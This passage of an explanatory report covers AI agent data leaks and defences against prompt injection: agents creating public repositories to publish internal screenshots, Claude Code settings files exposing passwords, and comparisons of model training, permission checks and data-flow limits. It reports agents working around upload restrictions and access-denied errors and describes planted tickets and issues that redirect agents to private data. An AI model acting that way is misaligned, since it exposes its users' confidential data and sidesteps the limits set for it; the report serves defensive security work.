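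A larger set of leaks came from agents trying to show their work to colleagues. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on September 29, 2026, reports more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public repositories. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations, or 343 according to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*. Images from a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees included a utility company's billing records. Images from a financial firm showed its internal treasury system and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

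In the cases Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to make a visible change to a program and prove that it worked. Reviewers needed images from before and after the change. GitHub accepted images in pull requests only through a web browser, but the agents worked from the command line, so some created a public repository and put the images there. Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model on a private version of Minesweeper. The agent noted that reviewers would see broken images because the project was private, so it made a public repository for the images. In the reasoning Glow quotes, the agent does not consider whether the images were confidential.

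At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a reusable set of instructions, and applied it to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

Companies had little chance of noticing the images. In 93 percent of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's personal account, which an audit of the company's own GitHub account would miss. Software that scans for leaked passwords generally reads text and misses anything inside an image.

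The total is harder to assess than the individual cases. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, or said whether any outsider downloaded them. The figure counts images, and more than a thousand of them came from one vendor, so it greatly overstates the number of separate mistakes. The agents' share of the blame is also uncertain. At around a third of the organisations, developers used gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code review. Glow says that agents found the tool themselves at several large organisations, so people may have chosen it elsewhere.

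On September 1, GitHub removed the original obstacle for many users by releasing a version of its command-line tool that can attach files to pull requests. The feature does not work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines. An agent that can attach an image privately has less reason to publish it, but it may still do something similar when it meets a different obstacle.

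### Passwords saved with permissions

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves a rule in a settings file in the project's folder. The rule sometimes contains the exact command, including any password in it, in plain text. Publishing the project with this file also exposes any password the file contains.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for the file in early November 2026 and found 104,185 copies, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these, 1,122, or about 1 percent, held at least one secret. They contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords and 122 Supabase service-role keys, the kind of key that bypassed the row-level rules in the Supabase test. One password belonged to the owner of a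 medical-records application's database.

Some coverage gives a larger figure of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* ties it to Claude Code's settings, but according to iTnews it also covers older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agent sessions. The larger figure includes the smaller one, so Menow's *Claude Code* warns against adding them together. Apiiro classified the secrets by format and context and did not try to use them. One organisation it contacted confirmed that its key had been live.

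GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, examined everything uploaded between January 2025 and November 7, 2026, including files that people later deleted, whereas Apiiro had mainly looked at what was public at one moment. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 projects, and that 5,343 of them, about one in six, worked when it detected them. The number of working credentials is better evidence of danger than Apiiro's count, because an intruder can't use a password that no longer works.

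The share of files with secrets also depends on where researchers look. An earlier search of about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, found 428 copies of the settings file, according to SecurityBrief. Of those, 33 contained credentials, or about one in thirteen. The sample was small, and people who publish packages may use passwords in their commands more often than other programmers.

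These counts are small compared with the ordinary rate of leakage. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to a repository). It also reports that developers who write code with Claude Code leak secrets at twice the usual rate. The agent may not be the cause, since those developers may also be less experienced or work on projects that need more credentials.

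Anthropic and the researchers disagree about how the files became public. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that when the program creates the file, it also sets Git, the software that tracks changes to a project, to ignore it. He concluded that people must have made the exposed files by hand. But GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that this setting is stored on one developer's computer and isn't copied with the project. A copy of the project on a second computer may therefore lack the protection.

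Two findings make Cherny's explanation unlikely for most of the files. Apiiro found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, a commit that changed the file listed Claude as a co-author. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. Apiiro also reproduced the fault with two of Anthropic's current models and attributed it to Claude Code itself. A better-trained model might avoid typing passwords into commands, but the program would still save any that the model typed.

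Cherny said that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the leaks, including a basic scan for secrets. Existing scanners offer only partial protection, since two popular ones both missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files. A password typed into a command often looks like an ordinary word. The leaks had become much rarer before Apiiro published its findings. GitGuardian's monthly count fell from a peak of 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian could not explain the drop.

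## The case for training the model to refuse

Many of the agents in the recorded cases used permissions that someone had deliberately given them. GitHub's server gave Invariant Labs' agent access to the private repositories because their owner had access, and nothing stopped the agents Glow investigated from creating public repositories for their screenshots. Whether such an action makes sense depends on the task, and the model is often the only component that processes both the task and the material.

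Whoever writes a fixed rule has to decide in advance what to forbid, but people ask agents for things that nobody anticipated. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix whatever users are complaining about. In one issue, a user asks the agent to copy a solution from the programmer's other project, which may be reasonable. In another, a user asks it to copy the salary file. A rule against taking instructions from strangers would block both requests, while one that lets the agent read other projects would allow both. A model that understands the task has a chance of telling them apart.

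Training also protects people whose software is badly built. Each business that connects its agent through a service account has to find and fix that mistake itself, but a more robust model benefits every application that adopts it, even if the application's owner doesn't know about prompt injection.

There is evidence that training changes behaviour well beyond a list of known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, the rate of data exfiltration fell from 14.1 percent with Sol to 4.3 percent with Astra. Another test begins just after the agent has met a barrier, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent, even though OpenAI built this test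 after it had finished training Astra. The same habit of working around barriers led to Glow's screenshots, when agents met an upload restriction and found a public way around it.

### Ranking instructions by source

The role labels on a model's input are useful only if the model has learned what to do when instructions from two sources conflict. An *instruction hierarchy* ranks the sources to settle such conflicts. The developer's standing instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text that a tool returns.

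OpenAI taught this ranking to an early model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions agree. The researchers split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model had to answer as it would have answered the whole request, so it learned to follow low-ranking instructions that fit the task. In the second kind, the instructions conflict. Another model wrote attacks to plant in legitimate conversations, and the correct answer was the one GPT-3.5 Turbo would have given without the attack. The trained model also resisted some kinds of attack that were missing from its training.

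The support ticket in the Supabase test is a straightforward case for this method. The developer asked to see the latest tickets, and the attacker's ticket came back as a tool result, so its instruction to read the private table has no authority. The model should display the ticket, including the planted instruction, but not read the private table.

The planted GitHub issue is a harder case. The programmer has asked the agent to work through the issues, which gives their contents some authority, and an agent that ignored every instruction in them couldn't fix the bugs they describe. The hierarchy determines whose wishes count, but the model still has to infer how far the programmer's request extends. It plausibly covers repairing the Pacman game but doesn't cover opening private repositories.

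The ranking also depends on correct labels. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists pasted text in user messages among the things that need different handling than in Opus 5. If the programmer copies a stranger's issue into the chat, the stranger's words get the user's rank, and the model can only guess from the content who wrote them.

### Training on simulated attacks

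Attackers change their wording, so a fixed collection of examples soon goes out of date. Adversarial training produces new attacks while the model is learning. OpenAI does this with an attacking model called GPT-Red, which plants instructions in an email, a file or other material that the model in training then uses for an ordinary task. GPT-Red earns a reward when the attack succeeds, and each model faces a stronger opponent as the other improves. The model in training has to complete the task as well as resist the attack, because a support desk can't use a model that avoids attacks by refusing to open any ticket.

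The simulation for the planted ticket could be a support database with a private table, and the attack would succeed if the tokens appeared in the ticket. The planted issue attack would succeed if a private file appeared in a public pull request. After training on many variations of each attack, the model should recognise when a stranger's text redirects the agent towards private data, even if the wording is unfamiliar.

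OpenAI's results with a smaller model, GPT-5-Mini, suggest that training a model to refuse carries over to some extent to cases unlike those it was trained on. OpenAI trained the model on conflicts between instructions and generated new attacks as training went on. The model's average score on 16 tests of robustness, some of them unlike the training material, rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, with little loss of other abilities. Astra's training produced a larger change in one test of planted text. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs. Astra read the board in some runs but never followed the instructions.

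### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also train separate models to screen the agent's inputs and outputs. One classifier can check what the user types, another can check each tool result before it enters the prompt, and a third can check the agent's replies and tool calls before the software sends or runs them. When a classifier finds something suspicious, the software can remove the text, warn the model or stop the session.

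In the Supabase test, a classifier on tool results might have caught the ticket when the database returned it. If it missed the ticket, a classifier on outputs could still have flagged the agent's attempt to write access tokens into a customer's ticket. The same two checks apply to the planted issue and to the pull request that carried the owner's salary. The output check is easier in both cases, because an access token looks much the same however the attacker phrased the request.

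Such safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic tested several models in a web browser against an automated, adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0 percent of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards lowered that rate only to 7.6 percent, but its improved ones lowered it to 1.4 percent. The improved safeguards also lowered the rate for Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, from 12.0 to 2.4 percent, which is below the rate for Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

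A classifier makes the same kind of judgement as the model it protects and can be wrong in the same way. Even a correct warning only helps if it prevents the leak. In the ShareLeak test, Microsoft's safety system flagged the request, but the customer data was sent out anyway.

### The developers' latest figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, so the results for Opus 5, released in July, are a fair guide to both models. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

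The most widely used outside test comes from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to measure their robustness. OpenAI says the benchmark reuses attacks from competitions that Gray Swan held earlier in 2026. Because these attacks are fixed, they do not adapt to the model being tested. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, describe a public competition of this kind.

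Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes prompt injection results for Opus 5. Attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent with 15. For Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 percent. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether extra safeguards were on. If the 15 attempts on Opus 5 were independent, at least one would succeed about 3 percent of the time, so the lower observed rate suggests that the successes cluster in a few scenarios where the model is weak.

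Anthropic also reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios with its safeguards on, which The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 by hiring professional attackers to work on 129 web environments kept out of training, and the Opus 5 test was probably the same one. "Solved" is too strong, because even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

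OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against Astra in 0.21 percent of attempts, down from 3.77 percent against Sol. Its direct attacks on Astra succeeded 0.01 percent of the time. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-Red adapted to Astra's answers in these tests, or whether production safeguards were on. OpenAI also reports results for 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark, with safeguards on. An attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0 percent against Sol.

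The number of attempts does not fully explain the difference between those two results. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21 percent each would give about 3 percent, well below 8.5 percent. Astra had trained against GPT-Red, so it was probably better prepared for GPT-Red's attacks than for anyone else's. Results for the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, fit this explanation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that they resisted GPT-Red's indirect attacks slightly better than Sol, but according to the passage Schneier quotes, they did worse than Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark.

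Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent can't be compared directly because Anthropic and OpenAI measured them somewhat differently. Anthropic reports 20.0 percent for Sol within 15 attempts and OpenAI reports 27.0 percent for the same model, so they must have used different attacks or settings. Opus 5 probably still does better than Astra, since Sol's rate was ten times Opus 5's in Anthropic's comparison and only about three times Astra's in OpenAI's.

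In Gray Swan's tracker, which covers 15 attacks, the attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent against Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's newest models. Claude models did almost as well. The worst model in the test, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, failed 94.3 percent of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports these figures but not whether the attacks adapted or whether Google's safeguards were on. A robust model protects every application built on it, but many applications run on other models.

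Earlier figures were much higher. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an older Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

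Models are clearly getting better at resisting attacks, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the tests keep changing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. Three months later, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03 percent of single attempts on Opus 4.8 in coding, or 2.09 percent with safeguards. Anthropic is unlikely to have made its model that much weaker, so the newer test was probably harder. Trustworthy comparisons put an old and a new model through the same test, as was done with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and with Sol and Astra. In both cases, the attack success rate fell by about two thirds.

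### What training cannot guarantee

The developers don't claim to have solved the problem. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls it a technically complex challenge and notes that agents open to the public are more exposed to untrusted text. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that a test without failures does not establish that a model will be reliable elsewhere.

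A new model can also be worse than the last in some respects. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 had good injection results but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. In the company's tests of agents without production safeguards, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its newer GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak (to talk into giving help they should refuse) and responded by adjusting what they refuse. A company that relies on the model's refusal therefore has to test it again after each upgrade, including those the developer describes as safer.

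Training has also not eliminated leaks that involve no attacker. Astra's 4.3 percent rate of data exfiltration in simulated workplaces is much lower than Sol's, but OpenAI designed those tests to be confusing and gave every task a safe solution. OpenAI also gave Astra a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, which reduced unauthorized transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 percent but left data exfiltration at 4.5 percent. An agent has no reason to ask about a disclosure it doesn't recognise as risky.

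### A customer who lies

The shop's instructions tell its agent to help customers with their orders. The impostor who says he is Ben asks for that help under a false name, without trying to override the instructions. The hierarchy therefore has no conflict to resolve, and a classifier that looks for malicious instructions won't find any.

A model's response depends only on the text it receives. If the impostor types exactly what Ben would have typed, the model is equally likely to disclose the address to either of them. Any training that makes it more likely to refuse this message will make it refuse Ben as often as the impostor. A more intelligent model has the same limit. It may notice that a caller hesitates over an old order, but an impostor who has learned Ben's order number and postcode shows few such signs.

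Training can teach the agent to follow the shop's procedure by insisting on verification when a customer is in a hurry, and refusing when someone who authenticated as Ana later claims to be Ben. This is worthwhile because some agents fail at both. But the procedure depends on a fact the agent can't learn from the conversation, such as whether the person has Ben's phone or has logged in to his account.

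OpenAI defines a direct attack as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions. A test built on that definition would not count requests like those for reset links in the Instagram takeovers as attacks. A model could therefore score perfectly on the test and still send a stranger the reset link for Ben's account, unless the server checked the address first.

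## The case for enforcing permissions outside the model

A model can't distinguish a customer from an impostor who types the same words, but a server can if only the customer has logged in to the account. Proponents of enforcing permissions outside the model therefore treat the model as an untrusted interface, much as web developers treat a customer's browser. The model may request anything, but ordinary software decides what the current user may see or change.

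### Assume the attacker controls the tools

An attacker who can put text in front of an agent may be able to use any of its tools, so David C advises designers to ask what that attacker could do with direct access to them. With direct access to the shop's tools, Ben could read every order and take over every account. The tools therefore need the same access checks behind an agent as they would on a public web page.

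David C therefore wants designers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that limits what the system can do, rather than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also recommends measures that make attacks harder, such as marking which parts of a prompt are data, but he warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool.

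OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency similarly advises that the systems behind the agent should decide whether to allow an action and should check every request, a principle called complete mediation. The advice applies whether the model misbehaves because of an attack, a badly written prompt or its own mistake. OWASP has since replaced the 2025 list with an edition that it says draws on research into thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information.

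OWASP also publishes a separate list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Its Identity and Privilege Abuse entry covers cases where leaked credentials let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. The list classifies the GitHub MCP demonstration as a supply-chain problem instead, which is a little odd, since GitHub's server was sound. Its guiding principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

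A rule in ordinary code behaves the same on the ten-thousandth attempt as on the first. If attacks on a model succeed 0.2 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, about 20 of ten thousand will succeed, while a correct ownership check will allow none. The check also keeps working when the company changes models. A developer can test it before release by logging in as one customer and requesting another's records.

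The check must be correct, though, and developers have often left it out. Broken object-level authorization tops OWASP's list of API weaknesses even though the remedy has long been well understood. David C describes similarly slow adoption of defences against SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when few websites used the known protections. Better defaults followed a decade of breaches. He offers this as a warning to build agents properly, but the slow adoption also supports the case for training the model.

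### Ben asks for Ana's order

Suppose Ben has logged in to the shop and wants to see Ana's order, number 1001. The shop's developers have given the agent this tool:

```
# The model chooses both arguments.
function get_order(customer_id, order_id):
    db = connect(SERVICE_ACCOUNT)
    return db.query("SELECT * FROM orders
                     WHERE customer_id = ? AND order_id = ?",
                    customer_id, order_id)
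```

Ben tells the agent that he is Ana and gives her customer number. If the model accepts the claim, it calls `get_order(ANA, 1001)` and the database returns her order. The query is parameterized, so this isn't SQL injection, and the database works as its developers intended. Ben can get the order because the model chooses the customer number and nothing else checks that it is his.

A safer version takes that choice away from the model:

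```
# The model chooses only order_id. The server supplies session.
function get_order(order_id, session):
    db = connect(AGENT_ROLE)
    db.set("current_customer", session.customer_id)
    return db.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?",
                    order_id)

# A rule stored in the database:
on table orders:
    show a row only if row.customer_id = current_customer
```

The server created the session when Ben logged in, and nothing he types to the agent can alter it. When the model requests order 1001, the database looks for a row that has that number and belongs to Ben. It finds none and returns an empty result. Ben would get the same result for an order number that doesn't exist, so he can't tell whether order 1001 is real.

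This version combines two protections. The customer number is a *session-bound argument*, a value the server takes from the user's login instead of from the model. The database rule is *row-level security*, which adds a condition to every query on the table. If a developer later writes a tool that lists orders and forgets to filter them by customer, the database will still return only Ben's orders.

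A small mistake can defeat both protections. `AGENT_ROLE` must be an account that the rule applies to, unlike the Supabase key that bypassed it. If the model writes its own SQL, as in Park's test agent, the developer must prevent it from changing `current_customer`, or it could switch the setting from Ben to Ana during Ben's session. Applications also reuse database connections to save time. If the server does not reset the setting for each request, a connection that has just served Ana may return her orders to Ben, even without an attacker.

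The same approach works for an agent's memory and other saved state. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a server that saves something like a shopping cart between requests and gives the client an identifier for it. Anyone who guesses or steals that identifier might open the cart, so the server must not accept it as proof of identity. The guidance recommends storing the cart under both the identifier and a user ID that the server takes from a verified token. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, storing notes by verified user would have kept other customers' records out of the shared memory.

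Session binding works only if the server has identified the right customer. It does not help when the agent picks the customer by name and postcode, as in the test with two matching customers. It also does not suit an agent that works for support staff, because the session then identifies an employee who is allowed to open any customer's account.

### Carrying a user's rights to another service

Suppose a separate delivery service holds the tracking records. Ben has logged in to the shop, but the delivery service has no record of his login. The shop could use a service account there too, but that would recreate the original problem.

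*Token exchange* avoids this. It is an extension of OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act for a user at another, and RFC 8693 defined it in 2020. After Ben logs in, the shop's server holds a token that represents him. The server sends this token to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and asks for a new one to use with the delivery service. It can also send a token that identifies the agent. The authorization server checks both, applies its own policy and issues something like this:

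```
subject:   ben
actor:     shop-support-agent
audience:  delivery-service
scope:     deliveries:read
expires:   in 5 minutes
```

The token's subject is the person whose rights apply, its audience is the service that should accept it, and its scope lists the kinds of action it permits. If the subject is Ben, a delivery service that checks the subject against each record will return his deliveries and reject a request for Ana's.

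RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from Ben. Naming the agent as a separate actor is better for investigators because they can then see in the logs which agent acted and for whom.

When one agent hands work to another, the user's identity has to go with it. If Ben asks for a refund, the support agent may pass the request to a finance agent with wider rights. If the finance agent checks only which agent called it, it could approve a refund Ben isn't entitled to. RFC 8693 lets a token record the earlier agents in the chain, but services should base their decisions only on the subject and the current actor.

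### The rules for MCP connections

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) bases its authorization rules on OAuth. Its *Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the July 2026 version, requires a client to specify which server it wants a token for. That server must reject any token not issued for it. If the MCP server calls another service, it must use a separate token and not pass on the one it received.

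Passing tokens through is banned, even though a forwarded token would identify the right user, because the service that receives it may wrongly assume that the MCP server has already checked it. The service's logs may also attribute the request to the wrong source, and a thief with a stolen token could extract data through an MCP server that forwards tokens without checking them. Token exchange is one way to obtain the separate token when the services trust the same authorization server.

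Another rule addresses the confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers connect many applications to an outside service under one shared identity. Once a user approves that identity, the service may store the approval and skip later consent prompts, so a malicious application could exploit approval the user gave to a different one. The MCP server must therefore get the user's consent for each application separately, showing the application's name and the permissions it requests.

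These rules control who may connect to a server, but they leave much of the record-level check to the developer. The main rules require servers to keep data from unauthorized parties without specifying how. A server could verify Ben's token correctly and then query the orders through a service account. A scope such as `orders:read` permits reading orders but doesn't specify whose. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without the server's own authorization logic as a common mistake.

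Authorization in MCP is also optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A server that communicates with a local program through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment. Many coding tools work this way, so the agent can reach whatever the programmer's stored token allows. New rules also take time to spread. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) noted in January that developers had implemented the June 2025 version of the specification more widely than the November one.

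### Checking each tool call

Some decisions depend on more than who owns a record. The shop might let customers cancel their own orders, but only before dispatch. Software between the model and the tools can check each call against a policy:

```
allow get_order     if order.customer = session.customer
allow cancel_order  if order.customer = session.customer
                       and order.status = "not dispatched"
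allow change_email  if the customer has confirmed the change
                       through a contact already on file
deny  everything else
```

Progent, a 2025 research system, provides a small language for writing such policies. Each rule covers a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A language model can also draft the rules from the user's request, which saves work but makes the protection depend partly on a model again. The risk is smaller if the model writes the rules before the agent reads anything from a stranger, because a planted instruction then cannot influence them.

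Such policies suit customer service better than coding. A shop's agent needs only a few tools with simple arguments, and software can easily look up who owns an order. A coding agent often needs a shell, and it is hard to predict what an arbitrary command will do. OWASP recommends avoiding open-ended tools where possible. For example, an agent that only has to save a file would get a file-writing tool instead of a shell. A programmer who wants an agent to build and test software can only partly follow that advice.

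According to the Model Context Protocol blog, MCP servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive. A policy could use these labels to decide which calls need extra checks, but each server writes its own labels, so they are only as reliable as the server.

A series of permitted calls can still cause a leak, as in Meged's attack on Anthropic's pipeline. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a security vendor's summary of the agent list, recommends monitoring for sequences in which each call looks legitimate but the combined result is unauthorized.

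Volume limits can reduce the damage when a rule is missing or wrong. The shop could limit each session to one customer's records, which would have prevented Zenity's replica from sending dozens in one email. OWASP classes rate limits as a way to contain harm rather than prevent it. David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack. A session in which Ben requests forty orders that aren't his should attract attention.

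### Confirming changes that are hard to reverse

A logged-in session does not prove that the account's owner wants every change made during it. Someone may have stolen Ben's password or sat down at his unlocked computer, or planted text may have misled the agent. *Step-up verification* requires fresh proof before the server carries out a sensitive request. If someone asks to change the email address on Ben's account, the server sends a code to the address or phone number already on file. It must not rely on a code sent to the new address, which would prove only that the requester controls that address.

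The message should describe the change, including the new address, so that Ben knows what he is approving. The code should work once, for a short time and for that change only. Otherwise an attacker could persuade Ben to confirm something harmless and then use the code to take his account. The server, rather than the agent, should count wrong guesses for each account.

OWASP also recommends human approval for high-impact actions and says developers can build it into the tool or the system behind it. It matters who gives the approval. If the agent asks "Are you sure?" in the chat, an impostor will answer yes. If Ben has connected his own AI assistant to his mailbox, that assistant could read the emailed code and complete the change without him. A prompt on his phone that his assistant cannot answer would be stronger evidence that he approved the change.

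A shop can also make the change easier to reverse, for example by delaying the new address for two days and notifying the old one, which gives Ben time to object. Delay doesn't prevent a disclosure, so a request to export all of an account's messages needs confirmation before the shop fulfills it. Extra checks will stop some honest customers from finishing what they came to do, so most shops would reserve them for a few actions.

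### Account recovery

The safeguards so far mostly depend on the server having identified the account owner. Row-level security needs a customer number and token exchange needs a token, both of which come from a login. Step-up verification needs a contact that still works. Someone locked out of an account may have none of these, and has to prove ownership before the server can grant any rights. The MCP rules do not help here because they do not cover how the authorization server is implemented.

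Recovery is simple if the owner can still read email at the old address:

```
function send_reset(username):
    account = find_account(username)
    send_link(to = account.email_on_file)
```

This function has no argument for an email address, so neither the requester nor the model can send the link to another address. Meta's system should have checked the address, but removing the argument is more reliable because it leaves no check to get wrong. The agent can still explain the procedure and start it.

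But many people need recovery because they have lost the old address. The company then needs other evidence, such as a recovery code it issued when they joined or a device that is still logged in. Personal details are weaker evidence, since an order number and a postcode may both be printed on a parcel's label, and an identity document proves little about an account opened under a pseudonym. Old contact details can also be unreliable, because phone companies reassign numbers and anyone can register a lapsed email domain.

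Every fallback is another way into the account, and an attacker will choose the weakest, as De Ceukelaire found with automated phone lines. Demanding stronger evidence of ownership keeps out more impostors but locks out some rightful owners. Better access rules can't remove this trade-off, because the server cannot determine who owns the account.

Software can still limit the harm from a wrong decision to restore account access. The server can notify every contact on file and wait several days before restoring access. A real owner who still reads the old address can then object. If nobody objects, the claim of lost access is somewhat more believable, although silence means little for a dormant account. After recovery, the server can block data exports and further address changes for a while.

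### When the agent already has every permission

The main objection to this view is that an attacker may need only the permissions the agent's user already has. In the GitHub MCP demonstration and the ServiceNow test, a permission system that worked perfectly would have approved every step.

Supporters reply that an agent rarely needs all of its user's permissions for one task. Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks* gives the example of a finance executive who asks an agent to check the day's meetings. If the agent receives the executive's own token, it can also read all the executive's email, alter the calendar and open every document. A token that could only read the calendar would be enough. The example is sound, although Auth0 sells authorization software and has a commercial interest in finer controls.

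For a programmer, the equivalent is a token limited to a single repository, which would have kept the private files out of reach in both the GitHub MCP demonstration and GitLost. GitHub lets users restrict a token to selected repositories, and apps can obtain tokens that expire after an hour.

Giving credentials a short lifetime addresses a different risk, which is that someone finds them later. If the passwords that Claude Code saved in its settings files had expired within an hour, most would have been useless to anyone who found them afterward. But a planted instruction takes effect while the agent is working and its credential is still valid, so an attack that takes thirty seconds works as well with a token that lasts an hour as with one that lasts a year.

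The MCP rules encourage clients to start with few scopes and request more when a server rejects a call. The protocol calls this step-up authorization, although it widens the agent's rights and does not necessarily involve a fresh check of the user's identity. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client should request every scope the server lists, so the agent's permissions can be broad from the start. Clients should also keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask for more. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now governs MCP, presents this as part of supporting agents that work for long periods across several systems. Keeping earlier scopes spares the user repeated approvals, but it can leave an agent with wide permissions late in a session, when it may be reading text from strangers.

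David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that read a stranger's issue could then do only what the stranger could, such as read the public code and post a comment. A request for private files planted in the issue would fail, but the agent also couldn't save a legitimate bug fix, because a stranger can't change the repository. The programmer could approve the fix or give the job to another agent with more rights, but that agent would have to work from material the stranger may have influenced.

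OWASP describes a mailbox assistant that only summarises messages. Removing its ability to send email prevents a planted message from making it forward the inbox to an attacker. But some tasks need the same permissions that an attacker wants. An assistant that answers email has to read private messages and write to outsiders, so its permissions allow both a reply that the user wants and one that includes another correspondent's bank details.

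Narrowing permissions also doesn't protect data the agent has already read. Suppose the programmer asks for help with the salary file and later, in the same session, with public issues. Dropping the agent's privileges when it opens a stranger's issue would prevent it from reading the file again, but the salaries would still be in its prompt. The agent could post them in a public comment, because even a stranger has permission to comment.

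## The case for restricting where data can flow

In the salary example, every permission was correct, but the system didn't check whether the contents of the salary file were allowed to appear in a public comment. People who want to restrict data flow would add that check. They assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and design the system so that a fooled model still can't send private data to someone who isn't entitled to it.

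For a planted instruction to steal data, the text must reach the model, the model must follow it, the agent must have access to something private, and the data must leave the system. Training concentrates on getting the model to ignore such instructions, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings. A designer who blocks the data from leaving doesn't have to anticipate the wording. The block can also stop accidental leaks. If the software around Glow's agents had blocked uploads of internal images to public repositories, the screenshots would have stayed private regardless of why the agents tried to upload them.

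### Three ingredients, or only two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. GitHub's MCP server provided all three in one tool. When researchers report such a flaw in a finished product, the vendor usually fixes it by closing the outbound channel. Users who combine tools from several sources have no vendor to do this, so Willison advises them never to give an agent all three. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

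Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's list. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
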